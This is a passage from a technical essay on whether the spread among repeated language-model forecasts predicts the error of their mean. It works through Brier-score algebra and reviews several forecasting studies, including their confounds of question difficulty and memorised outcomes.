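In this form, disagreement helps when the accuracy of the samples is held fixed. If a developer replaces one sample with another that is just as accurate but differs more from the rest, the mean will improve. Aitchison and colleagues use this form to explain why their best teams of five forecasts mixed several models. But the accuracy of the samples usually changes too between a question where the runs agree and one where they don't, so we can't conclude from this form that the mean is better where the runs disagree, or from the first version that it is worse there. For a related reason, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn developers against simply maximising disagreement, since doing so may reduce the individual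 members' accuracy.

Wood and colleagues also stress that this form of the decomposition applies only to squared error with a plain average. Many forecasting systems instead issue a median, a trimmed mean or an average of log-odds, which can do worse than a typical sample. The median on question B is 10%. If the event happens, the median scores 0.81, while a randomly chosen sample scores 0.7411 on average. For a logarithmic score, an equally clean decomposition requires averaging log-odds. Aitchison and colleagues average plain probabilities and score them logarithmically. Before clipping, their team's score still can't be worse than its members' average score, but the size of the improvement depends on the outcome as well as the disagreement.

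### Wide spreads gather near 50%

Mean forecasts near 0% or 100% can't have a wide spread. If the mean is 2%, most of the samples must be close to 2%, because none of them can go below zero to balance a high one. To find the exact limit, consider the average of pk(1 − pk) over the samples. This equals m minus the average of pk², and the average of pk² is m² + s². So

average of pk(1 − pk) = m(1 − m) − s²

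Each pk lies between 0 and 1, so the left side can't be negative. Therefore

s² ≤ m(1 − m)

The spread can be at most 50 points when the mean forecast m is 50%, about 36 points when m is 15%, and 14 points when m is 2%. It reaches this limit only if every sample is either 0% or 100%. Real forecasts will rarely come close, but the limit still affects comparisons, because a question with a spread of 20 points can't have a mean forecast of 2%.

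m(1 − m) is also the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast. If events with a forecast of m happen with frequency m, the average score is m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m², which simplifies to m(1 − m). For m = 15%, this is the 0.1275 we calculated earlier. The same expression therefore limits the spread and gives the expected error of a calibrated forecaster. It is largest at m = 50%, so spread and error can rise together even if spread contains no information that m lacks.

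Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its runs always vary by 0.4 in log-odds. Its spread will be about 10 points on questions where the mean forecast is 50%, 5 points where it is 15%, and 1 point where it is 3%. Its expected Brier scores on those questions are 0.25, 0.1275 and 0.0291. Spread would then predict error very well across all questions, but only because both depend on how close the forecast is to 50%, which is already clear from the forecast itself.

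One possible remedy is to divide s by its limit, √(m(1 − m)), which gives a number between 0 and 1. The adjusted spread is 0.12 for forecasts of 1% and 5%, and 0.10 for forecasts of 45% and 55%. This removes only the effect of the limit, and the adjusted spread may still vary with m for other reasons. It is safer to compare questions that have the same mean forecast.

The equation for the limit also leads to a helpful interpretation of spread. Sale and colleagues treat the true probability as if it were a random draw from the samples. The mean forecast is then calibrated, and its expected score, m(1 − m), splits into two parts. The average of pk(1 − pk) is the error that would remain if we learned which sample was right, and s² is the error that learning this would remove. These parts are 0.1265 and 0.0010 on question A, and 0.1089 and 0.0186 on question B.

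Both pairs add up to 0.1275, so even in this ideal case, a wide spread wouldn't imply that the mean forecast will do worse. It would imply that more research could help more, which may be useful when allocating a search budget. The mean forecast will do worse on questions with widely spread forecasts only if it is miscalibrated on them, which we can find out only by looking at actual outcomes.

### What spread can add to the mean forecast

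Take all the questions that share the same mean forecast m and the same spread s, and let q be the share of them on which the event happens. A share q of these questions will have a Brier score of (1 − m)², and the rest will have a score of m². The average is

q(1 − m)² + (1 − q)m² = q − 2qm + m²

To see how this differs from the score of a calibrated forecast, subtract m(1 − m), which is m − m²:

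q − 2qm + m² − m + m² = (q − m) − 2m(q − m) = (q − m)(1 − 2m)

So the expected Brier score of the mean forecast is

m(1 − m) + (q − m)(1 − 2m)

The spread doesn't appear in this formula. It can matter only through q, so it adds information about error only where it indicates miscalibration.

In our earlier example, m was 15% and events happened 25% of the time on questions with a wide spread. The formula gives the same expected score as before, 0.1275 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.1975. If events happen 12% of the time on questions with a narrow spread, the expected score there is 0.1275 − 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.1065, so spread would be a very good guide to error in this example.

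A forecast of 15% is miscalibrated on the narrow questions too, yet it gets a lower Brier score there than a calibrated 15% forecast would. This is because an event with a 12% chance is easier to predict than one with a 15% chance. As *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes, calibration error and the Brier score don't always move together. We can separate the two effects by writing the expected score in another way:

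q(1 − q) + (q − m)²

The first term is the score from forecasting q, and the second is the amount added by forecasting m instead. On the wide questions these are 0.1875 and 0.0100. The score there is 0.07 worse than for a calibrated 15% forecast, but correcting the forecast to 25% would improve it by only 0.01. The other 0.06 comes from the events being harder to predict.

A calibration check usually does not rule all this out, because it groups questions by forecast alone. Imagine 1,300 questions with a mean forecast of 15%, of which 300 have a wide spread and 1,000 a narrow one. If events happen at the rates above, there will be 75 on the wide questions and 120 on the narrow ones. The total of 195 is exactly 15% of 1,300, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

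Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting loss "grouping loss". In their example, a calibrated test assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup does. They show that splitting cases with the same forecast by a second feature reveals at least part of this loss. Spread could be that feature. For the 1,300 questions, forecasting 25% on the wide ones and 12% on the narrow ones would improve the average Brier score from 0.1275 to 0.1245. The gain is only 0.003, although the average scores of the two groups differ by 0.091. Spread can therefore help decide which forecasts to trust even if using it to adjust them hardly improves their accuracy.

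Perez-Lebel and colleagues also point out that grouping similar forecasts exaggerates grouping loss. Researchers have to group them, for example from 10% to 20%, because few questions will have a mean forecast of exactly 15%. The true probabilities then vary within the group even if every forecast is right. If the group is split by spread, the wide questions might have an average forecast of 17% and the narrow ones 13%, since there is more room for disagreement closer to 50%. Events would then happen more often on the wide questions, but if the mean forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the gap between them would explain the whole difference.

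The factor (1 − 2m) determines how much a given amount of miscalibration changes the expected score. If events happen ten points more often than forecast, the expected score rises by 0.09 when m is 5%, by 0.02 when m is 40%, and not at all when m is 50%. Spread could still help improve a forecast of 50%. If events happened 70% of the time on questions with widely spread forecasts and a mean of 50%, forecasting 70% on them would lower the expected score to 0.21. Spread could be most useful as a warning of error when the mean forecast is near 0% or 100%, but it also has the least room to vary there. At a mean forecast of 5%, it cannot exceed 22 points.

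## What forecasting systems report about spread and accuracy

Spread can add to what the mean forecast tells us only if events happen more or less often than forecast when the runs disagree. Many developers have the data to check this, because they run a model several times on questions that later resolve. Most of them report only an average spread or how much averaging improved the score. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) sorted individual questions by spread and looked at the errors, which makes theirs the most direct evidence so far.

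### Sorting questions by spread

Dai and colleagues used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. They collected three forecasts per question from Claude Sonnet 4 and ten from each of six open models. For each model, they ranked the questions by the variance of its forecasts and plotted the Brier score against the rank, averaging over a moving window of 300 questions. They also asked each model to state its confidence after giving an answer, and made the same plot with the questions ranked by stated confidence.

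Questions with higher stated confidence did not generally have lower Brier scores. The variance of the samples was a better guide to accuracy, but it discriminated less well among the questions where it was high. On this evidence, a small spread is somewhat reassuring, but a very large spread is little more worrying than a large one.

The result is a set of curves, with no correlation coefficient, and the curves are less precise than they look. Each window of 300 questions covers almost a fifth of the test set, so each curve contains only about five separate groups of questions. For forecasts like these, chance alone would typically move a group's average Brier score by about 0.014. Claude's curve also relies on standard deviations estimated from only three runs, and such estimates are typically off by about 50%.

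A more serious problem is that Dai and colleagues did not compare questions with the same mean forecast. Error would rise with spread even for the calibrated model described earlier, whose runs always vary by 0.4 in log-odds, because its spread in probability and its expected error are both largest near 50%. Their plot therefore doesn't show whether spread helps predict error once the mean forecast is known.

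The flattening at high variance may have a similar cause. Once most questions in the window have means near 50%, their scores are all close to 0.25, so the error has little room to rise further.

The models were also weak forecasters. Only 17% of the events in the test set happened, so always answering 17% would have scored 0.141. No developer could have known that percentage exactly in advance, but all seven models did worse than 0.141, scoring between 0.146 and 0.185 for single forecasts and between 0.143 and 0.169 for averages. The best current systems make different mistakes, and their spread may predict those mistakes better or worse than it did for these models.

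Dai and colleagues wanted to show that their own measure of uncertainty works better than sampling. They trained a small language model to read a question and one initial forecast, and to return a distribution over the event's probability. The training data included outcomes and human forecasts, so the small model could learn which kinds of question people disagree about. (For Polymarket questions, which make up about three quarters of the test set, "disagreement" means that the market price moved around over time.) The basic building block is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If its mean is m, its variance is

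m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

A beta distribution with α = 30 and β = 20 and one with α = 3 and β = 2 both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 points. For the same mean, a smaller sum of α and β therefore means more uncertainty about the forecast.

This variance rose with the Brier score more consistently than the variance of the samples did. That is probably due in part to the formula, because the numerator m(1 − m) is the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast. The variance would therefore track error even if α + β were the same for every question. The small model mixes five Beta distributions, which weakens this relationship but doesn't remove it. Its performance is still interesting because its only inputs are the wording of the question and a single forecast, so it has no direct information about how much the original model's runs disagree.

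### Two systems with different spreads

Studies more often compare the average spread of whole systems. Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, built a system in which one GPT-4o agent plans the work and calls other agents to search Google or run simulations in Python. In April 2024 they collected 201 questions due to resolve within two weeks, and ran the system three times on each. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 without tools.

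| | Three runs with tools | Four models without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 9.2 points | 15.0 points |
| Brier score of the mean | 0.170 | 0.218 |
| Brier score of one forecast | 0.180 (drawn at random) | 0.210 to 0.265 |

The human crowd scored 0.172. The system with tools had both the narrower spread and the better score, and Hsieh and colleagues describe its agents as more consistent and better calibrated.

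This comparison is weak evidence that narrow spread indicates accuracy, because it has only two data points and they differ in many ways. Three runs of one GPT-4o system would probably agree more than four different models even if none of them had tools. Search may also both improve accuracy and narrow the spread, by giving every run the same recent facts. Either explanation could hold even if spread did not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones within a system.

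For example, the runs with tools could have had a spread of 4 points on half the questions and 14 on the other half, while their mean scored 0.170 on both halves. The models without tools could have had spreads of 10 and 20 points, while their mean scored 0.218 on both halves. The averages would then be close to those that Hsieh and colleagues report, and the system with the narrower spread would be more accurate. But within either system, the spread of a particular forecast would not predict its error. The averages could also be the same if, within each system, error were lower on the questions where the runs disagreed more.

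The published averages suggest that spread varied enough across questions to test whether it predicts error. The four models' Brier scores average 0.248, and their mean forecast scored 0.218. By the ambiguity decomposition, the average s² was the difference, 0.030. If spread had been 15 points on every question, the average s² would have been only 0.0225. Assuming that 15 points is a plain average over questions, the standard deviation of spread across questions must have been roughly 9 points. Hsieh and colleagues do not report whether the questions with larger spreads also had larger errors.

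The paper's conclusion that an ensemble helps only if its members are already well calibrated is too strong. The mean of the four models scored worse than GPT-4o alone because the other three all scored worse than a constant 50%. But it scored much better than a model picked at random would on average, and under squared error it can never score worse. A developer who didn't know in advance which model was best would therefore still have gained from averaging.

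### Fifty runs per question

Alur and colleagues collected far more runs. Their AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several independent agents on the same question. Each agent searches for information, using earlier results to choose its next query, before giving a probability. The agents mostly use OpenAI's o3 model. A supervising model then looks into their disagreements, and a final step recalibrates the forecast.

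Each agent does its own research, so the agents' paths can diverge widely. Alur and colleagues say that an individual run may miss a key piece of information, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, or produce an outlier because of the model's randomness. In the first two cases, a wide spread would mean that at least one run made a mistake that another avoided, but a reader couldn't tell from the spread which run to believe or whether the mean is far off.

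Alur and colleagues tested how many forecasts are worth running on each question. They used 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They asked about each market as of five dates, which gave 1,610 questions, and ran 50 forecasts on each question. They then repeatedly drew smaller random sets from the 50 and scored the average of each set. Most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts, and they settled on ten as a cautious standard.

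Alur and colleagues report only the average score for each number of runs, not the spread on individual questions or how it relates to error. Their data would be well suited to testing that relationship. Fifty runs give a much more precise standard deviation than the three or ten that Dai and colleagues used, and there are enough questions to compare wide and narrow spreads at similar mean forecasts. The five questions about each market share an outcome, however, so the effective number of questions is closer to 322 than to 1,610.

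The test would have to account for leakage, because agents that find the outcome online will both agree with one another and be right, which would link low spread to low error for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results in one of their benchmarks leaked later information. An open model from OpenAI seemed to beat every other model they compared on the market questions, with a score of 0.1076, but about 17% of its news queries had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

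Technical failures can also distort the spread. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that runs five trials per question and records a forecast of 50% for any trial that fails, for example because of a network timeout. If four trials return 95% and the fifth fails, the plain mean drops to 86% and the spread becomes 18 points. The Frontier Airlines forecasts had the same spread, but because one prompt had led the model to misuse a base rate. The system reduces the effect on its combined forecast by averaging log-odds, which gives about 91%, but a developer who wants to use the spread should exclude failed trials.

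### How much of the error is noise between runs

The gain from averaging also shows how much of a single forecast's error comes from variation between runs. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, averaging ten of the AIA Forecaster's runs improved its Brier score by 0.0042, or 3.6% of a single forecast's score of 0.1182. But Alur and colleagues give a single forecast's score as 0.1199 in another comparison on the same questions, which would raise the share to 4.9%.

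For Hsieh and colleagues' system, the same calculation gives a difference of 0.010, or 5.6% of the single forecast's 0.180. If the runs vary independently, an average of three still contains a third of the noise and an average of ten contains a tenth, so we can correct the differences by dividing them by two thirds and nine tenths respectively.

| | AIA Forecaster | AIA Forecaster, second figure | Hsieh and colleagues |
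|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 | 0.1199 | 0.180 |
| Mean forecast | 0.1140 (ten runs) | 0.1140 (ten runs) | 0.170 (three runs) |
| Difference as a share of one forecast's score | 3.6% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Share after correcting for the noise left in the mean | 3.9% | 5.5% | 8.3% |

These shares are rough because the score of a single forecast depends on which run is randomly drawn for each question. With a typical spread of 6.5 points and 498 questions, the draw would typically move the AIA Forecaster's average score by about 0.002. That is enough to explain why Alur and colleagues report two different figures for the same quantity, and it makes the estimated share uncertain by nearly two percentage points. The share for Hsieh and colleagues, based on 201 questions and a wider spread, is uncertain by about three points. Alur and colleagues conclude from such variation that studies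 that run a model only once per question understate the uncertainty in their results.

We can't make the same calculation for the models that Dai and colleagues tested. Averaging ten forecasts improved one of them, Qwen3-32B, from 0.158 to 0.143, but they produced the single forecast at temperature zero. It therefore isn't a random member of the set they averaged, and some of the improvement may come from the change in temperature.

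Even allowing generously for uncertainty, averaging any number of runs would leave around nine tenths or more of a single run's error in these two systems. The remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events and from mistakes the runs share. On the ForecastBench questions, letting the agents search improved the AIA Forecaster's score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, about twice the improvement from averaging ten runs instead of using one. A developer with a limited budget might do better spending it on the agents' research than on more runs.

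Training can also improve forecasts without reducing noise much. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different scoring rules as the reward, and divides their improvements over the untrained model into less bias, more information and less noise. Noise here means any variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcomes, which includes more than variation between runs. The version trained on the Brier score had the largest estimated gain from information and gained little from reduced noise. These estimates rely on a statistical model that doesn't reproduce the observed scores exactly.

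Spread could still be a good warning sign of error even though noise accounts for only a small share of that error. Suppose the runs have a spread of 2 points on one question and 12 points on another. Noise adds only 0.0004 to the expected score of a single forecast on the first question and 0.0144 on the second, but the mean forecast could still be far less reliable on the second. The gain from averaging reflects only how much noise contributes to error, not how well spread ranks questions by error.

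The same caution applies to reports that a model is very consistent. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between responses and 4% was between repeated calls. These were survey forecasts rather than probabilities of events. The high consistency was a good reason to use the mean of the three calls, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate, or whether repeated calls varied more on responses that the model predicted badly.

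### Contradictions between related questions

A developer can ask a model several logically connected questions instead of repeating one. If the model gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 60% chance that someone else will, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, and the developer can tell before the election. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2025) tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves more also have worse Brier scores.

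They used ten kinds of check. The negation check compares a question with its opposite, and the paraphrase check compares two wordings of the same question. The conditional check tests whether the forecast chance of A and B both happening equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A. A language model wrote the related questions, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship.

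To measure how bad a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as market prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In their market, a trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the election example, the trader moves the 50% to about 45% and the 60% to about 55%, so that the two add up to 100%. This earns about 0.01 whoever wins. For a question and its opposite with forecasts a and b, the largest guaranteed profit is

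−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

If a and b add up to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, so both pairs are ten points away from 100%. But the guaranteed profit from the first pair is about 0.057, more than five times the profit from the second. This measure therefore penalises contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%, as the logarithmic score does but the Brier score doesn't. Paleka and colleagues also used a second, "frequentist" measure, which compares the contradiction with the random error of a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times.

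A check counts as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the paraphrase check on more than half of the pairs. Each forecast came from a separate query, so some failures may reflect variation between runs. If a model's forecasts of a question near 50% have a standard deviation of 7 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is roughly the gap that counts as a failure. About three pairs in ten would then fail even if the wording were identical. The paraphrase check is therefore close to measuring spread from two runs with slightly different prompts.

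Paleka and colleagues compared the results with Brier scores on two sets of resolved questions, 242 from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. A positive correlation means that forecasters with more contradictions had worse scores.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks combined, arbitrage measure | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten checks combined, frequentist measure | 0.85 | 0.66 |
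| Conditional, arbitrage measure | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase, arbitrage measure | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation, arbitrage measure | 0.60 | −0.36 |

Each data point in these correlations is a forecaster, meaning a model with a particular style of prompt. The plots show only 14 forecasters for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions. With 12 independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and these points aren't fully independent, since several are the same model with and without written reasoning. The paraphrase check, which most resembles spread, showed little or no relationship on the news questions. The conditional check showed a much stronger relationship on both sets, but it was among the best of ten checks, so its figures probably overstate the relationship somewhat.

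Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, particularly on the frequentist measure, but with so few forecasters this advantage is uncertain.

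They did not test whether a given forecaster made larger errors on the questions where it contradicted itself. As with the comparison between systems with and without tools, we can't infer this from the averages. They published the questions, forecasts and scores, so other researchers can run the test.

If contradictions caused much of the error, removing them should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the consistent prices that the trader would choose. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks they had been corrected for, but neither their Brier scores nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. A forecaster can be consistent without knowing anything about the world. If it answers 50% to every question, it will pass the negation and paraphrase checks, and its repeated forecasts will have no spread.

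## Testing the signal and separating it from question difficulty

A language model's errors may be larger where its runs disagree simply because those questions are hard for any forecaster. If so, a simple forecast made without any language model would also do worse on them. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, ran this check on forecasts of asset returns. The simple forecast's errors rose with the models' disagreement almost exactly as the models' own errors did.

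### Seven advisers and a forecast of no change

The forecasts come from iPulse AI, an investment research platform that prompts versions of Google's Gemini to analyse an asset from seven perspectives, including one that looks for weak balance sheets and another that follows economic cycles. Between April and July 2026 the platform issued four batches of forecasts for returns over about three months. Ramdowar compared these with the actual returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, which gives 928 outcomes. The combined forecast is the average of the seven, and their disagreement is the standard deviation, calculated in the same way as s but in percentage points of return instead of probability.

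Ramdowar then sorted each batch into quarters by disagreement. The table gives the average distance between forecast and actual return, in percentage points, for the combined forecast and for a forecast of no price change. The last column estimates how much the prices would typically move over the period, based on the 60 trading days before the forecast.

| Disagreement | Error of the combined forecast | Error of "no change" | Past volatility |
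|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

The errors in the first column double as agreement falls, but so does the error of "no change", a forecast that doesn't use the models. Relative to "no change", the combined forecast did 0.52 points better in the highest quarter than in the lowest, with a 95% interval from 1.74 points better to 0.69 points worse. So there is no evidence that the models improved on "no change" by more when they agreed.

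Past volatility probably explains most of the pattern. The seven forecasts lay further apart for assets whose prices had recently moved a lot, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.69 in the four batches. Ramdowar regressed the logarithm of the error on both past volatility and disagreement among the forecasts, controlling for the size of the forecast, the recent price trend, the type of asset and the batch. A one-standard-deviation increase in past volatility was associated with a rise of 0.358 in the log error, which means an error roughly 43% larger. The same increase in disagreement was associated with a rise of 0.006 in the log error (95% interval −0.072 to 0.079), or less than 1%. The data are therefore compatible with a small effect of disagreement in either direction.

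Volatility was also better for choosing which forecasts to keep. Keeping the quarter of assets with the least disagreement reduced the average error from 15.15 to 10.31 points, and keeping the quarter with the lowest volatility reduced it to 7.97. But this advantage depends heavily on the earliest of the four batches, without which it shrinks from 2.34 points to 0.02. Volatility takes almost no computation, so disagreement among seven model runs would have to outperform it to be worth using.

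Dividing disagreement by volatility to remove the effect of difficulty made selection worse. The quarter of assets with the lowest ratio had an average error of 18.45 points, higher than with no selection, because a very volatile asset can have a low ratio even when its forecasts are far apart.

The combined forecast had almost no skill, which is a more serious weakness in the study than its use of returns instead of probabilities. The forecast's average error was slightly larger than that of predicting "no change", and its correlation with actual returns was only 0.027. Half of the forecasts were also within 3.16 points of zero, and a forecast's error can't differ from the "no change" error by more than the forecast's distance from zero. The two columns of errors were therefore likely to look similar regardless of the models' skill. Ramdowar points out this limit. The results show convincingly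 that error can rise steeply with disagreement even when the forecaster has almost no skill. They are much weaker evidence on whether disagreement would identify the less accurate forecasts of a skilled system.

Ramdowar founded the company that develops iPulse AI, and designed the analysis after a first look at the data, without preregistering it. The commercial interest is less worrying than usual because the result doesn't make the product look good. A bigger concern is that the four forecast periods overlap, so a single movement of the whole market could affect most of the 928 outcomes.

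Researchers could run the same check on probabilities. On the test set of Dai and colleagues, a constant forecast of 17%, the overall frequency of yes, scores 0.029 when an event doesn't happen and 0.689 when it does. Its average score would probably also rise with the variance of a model's samples, because narrow spreads occur mostly at forecasts near 0%, where few events happen. Any part of the rise in the model's own score that the constant forecast shares would not be evidence of where the model goes wrong.

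Even if the spread only measures question difficulty, it can be useful when no other measure of difficulty is available. A share's volatility over the past 60 days gives some idea of how hard its price is to forecast, but most elections and court rulings have no comparable record. However, for yes-or-no questions, the mean forecast already gives some indication of difficulty, so the spread has to improve on it to be useful.

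### Panels of economists and analysts

Economists have long used disagreement among professional forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty about growth or inflation. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), whom Ramdowar cites, showed where this goes wrong. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a part common to the whole panel and a part of their own. The expected squared error of a typical forecaster is then

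variance of the common part + disagreement

An oil embargo that nobody foresaw belongs to the common part. The panel may have disagreed no more than usual beforehand, but all its inflation forecasts will be too low. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to uncertainty only while the variance of the common part is small or steady. That variance usually grows with the time to the outcome, since more unforeseen things can happen. Glas (2020), which Ramdowar also cites, found that the relationship between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the forecast setting and on how researchers measure each.

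*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites some evidence that disagreement among people goes with larger errors. In professional forecasting data, Reia and Fontanari (2021) found that the panel's average had larger errors when the individual estimates were more spread out. This could also be an effect of difficulty, since everyone finds inflation harder to predict in turbulent years.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) tested whether financial analysts' earnings forecasts had larger errors after earnings calls that language models disagreed about more. They gave seven models, each from a different company, the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 calls that large American firms held in 2024. The models scored managers' answers on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and exposure to political risk.

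Over 1,826 calls, the models' disagreement did not predict the error of the analysts' later average forecast (coefficient −0.0041, t-statistic −0.63). In the same regression, the analysts' own disagreement before the call did predict it (coefficient 0.7262, t-statistic 5.70). The analysts' result resembles what Reia and Fontanari found and could have the same explanation, because the regression doesn't control for how unpredictable each firm's earnings usually are.

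This is only indirect evidence about sampled forecasts, because the models scored a text instead of forecasting earnings, and the errors were the analysts'. On average, only about a third of the variation in the scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models consistently scoring higher than others, and the rest came from how particular models responded to particular calls. This result counts against the idea that models disagree because the material is ambiguous for any reader.

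Boustanifar and Mansouri removed the consistent differences by standardising each model's scores before measuring disagreement. Forecasters who compare several models could similarly subtract each model's average forecast before measuring spread.

### What weather ensembles do differently

Weather forecasting is the most successful example of using spread to predict error. A weather service knows the present state of the atmosphere only approximately, so it runs its physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. On days when these small differences grow quickly, the runs diverge and the forecast is less certain. The link between the spread of the runs and the error of their average forecast is called the spread–skill relation.

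A language model's runs differ mainly because tokens are chosen at random, and this randomness does not represent a known error in the information the model starts from. Weather services compare spread with error over thousands of past forecasts and adjust the ensemble if the spread is typically too small. Developers of language models could make the same comparison, but changing the temperature alone won't create a relationship between spread and error if none exists.

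Even in an ideal ensemble, spread correlates only moderately with the error of individual forecasts. Suppose errors are normally distributed, and on each day their standard deviation is exactly equal to the spread. Let c be the standard deviation of the spread across days, divided by its average. The correlation between the spread and the size of the error is then

a c / √(1 + c² − a²), where a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

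If the spread varies by half its average, the correlation between spread and error is about 0.51, and if it varies by a quarter, about 0.31. The correlation can't be close to 1, because an uncertain forecast will sometimes be almost exactly right by luck. Meteorologists therefore often group days with similar spreads and compare the groups' average errors. Grouping is also a good way to present results for probabilities.

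In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark in which several language models repeatedly forecast the same live questions, disagreement between the models is higher a week or more before the event than in the last few days. The Brier score of the mean forecast hardly changes over that time. The earliest points are noisy, with as few as 18 forecasts in a two-day period compared with about 140 in the last week, and may come from different questions than the later ones. But if the result holds up, the spread between models can narrow without any gain in accuracy. A test that mixes forecasts made at different times should therefore compare questions with similar times to resolution.

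### Remembered outcomes

Leakage can produce a strong but misleading correlation between spread and error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 past questions and remembers the outcomes of 300 from its training data. On those 300, every run gives nearly the right answer, so the spread is about 1 point and the average Brier score is about 0.001. On the other 700, the spread is always 10 points and the average score is 0.22. If the scores on those 700 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the correlation between spread and error over all 1,000 questions is about 0.43. But the spread is the same on all 700 questions the model actually had to forecast, so it can't predict which of those forecasts will have larger errors.

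Comparing questions with the same mean forecast doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the model has memorized the outcomes of some of the questions where its mean forecast is about 97%. Its runs on those questions will agree closely and be right, while its runs on the others will vary more and sometimes be wrong. Spread then provides information that the mean doesn't, because it separates memorized outcomes from actual forecasts. Live questions have no outcomes to memorize yet, so the signal will disappear as soon as the developer uses the system on them.

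The effect of memory on scores can be large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports Brier scores for three models on 568 resolved questions and on the 414 of those that were free of contamination. Scores were worse on the smaller set, where they rose from 0.183 to 0.242, from 0.161 to 0.212 and from 0.182 to 0.248. From these averages, the models' scores on the 154 excluded questions work out to about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.005. Those questions may also have been easier, but forecasters rarely get scores that low without knowing the answers.

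Douven shows how this can distort a comparison between models. He asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without letting them search the web. Five were small models run on a local computer, and ten were larger commercial models. On the first 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.345, which was 35.8% worse than the larger models' 0.254. Douven then looked at 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, some of them newly collected. The gap fell to 8.9%, with scores of 0.340 and 0.312.

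The small models did about equally well on both sets, while the larger ones did much worse on the clean questions. We would expect this if the larger models, most of which have later cutoffs, had remembered many of the outcomes. A difference in the questions doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the gap was still only 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original set. Individual models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose the right side 70% of the time on questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of the time on later ones.

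Douven had each model answer once, so he can't report spread across runs. He does report how far the forecasts were from 50%, which gives a hint about spread. Two of the Gemini models gave significantly more extreme forecasts on questions from before their cutoffs, but the Claude models were more accurate on such questions without giving more extreme forecasts. Developers therefore can't rely on extreme forecasts to find leakage.

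Li and colleagues found no comparable advantage on older questions. Their four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, slightly worse than on later ones. The models in both studies saw only the question, so the results may differ because Douven's questions covered better-known events. Douven required at least 75 traders per question, while Li and colleagues drew their sample from more than 600,000 markets, many of them presumably obscure. In Li and colleagues' data, heavily traded questions were a little easier than lightly traded ones before the cutoff and a little harder after it, for all four Claude models. A similar average score before and after the cutoff therefore doesn't rule out leakage on prominent events.

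Boustanifar and Mansouri offer a useful test for memory. Two of their seven models had cutoffs in the middle of 2024, so they compared changes in those models' scores around the cutoff with changes in the other five models' scores over the same months. One of the two, DeepSeek, gave sentiment scores that correlated 0.17 with the stock market's reaction before its cutoff and 0.27 after it. If memory had been helping DeepSeek, the correlation should have fallen. The correlation for the other five models rose by the same amount, which suggests that the calls changed and DeepSeek did not. Researchers could test spread in the same way. If spread stops predicting error after one model's cutoff but still predicts it over the same months for models with different cutoffs, memory is the likely cause.

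### A formula that looks like spread

Douven also reports "a pure model-disagreement signal", which sounds like direct evidence that spread is useful. He trained a small neural network to combine the 15 forecasts, and then ran an automated search for simple formulas that reproduce its output. The simplest useful one was

1 / (1 + e^(H − G))

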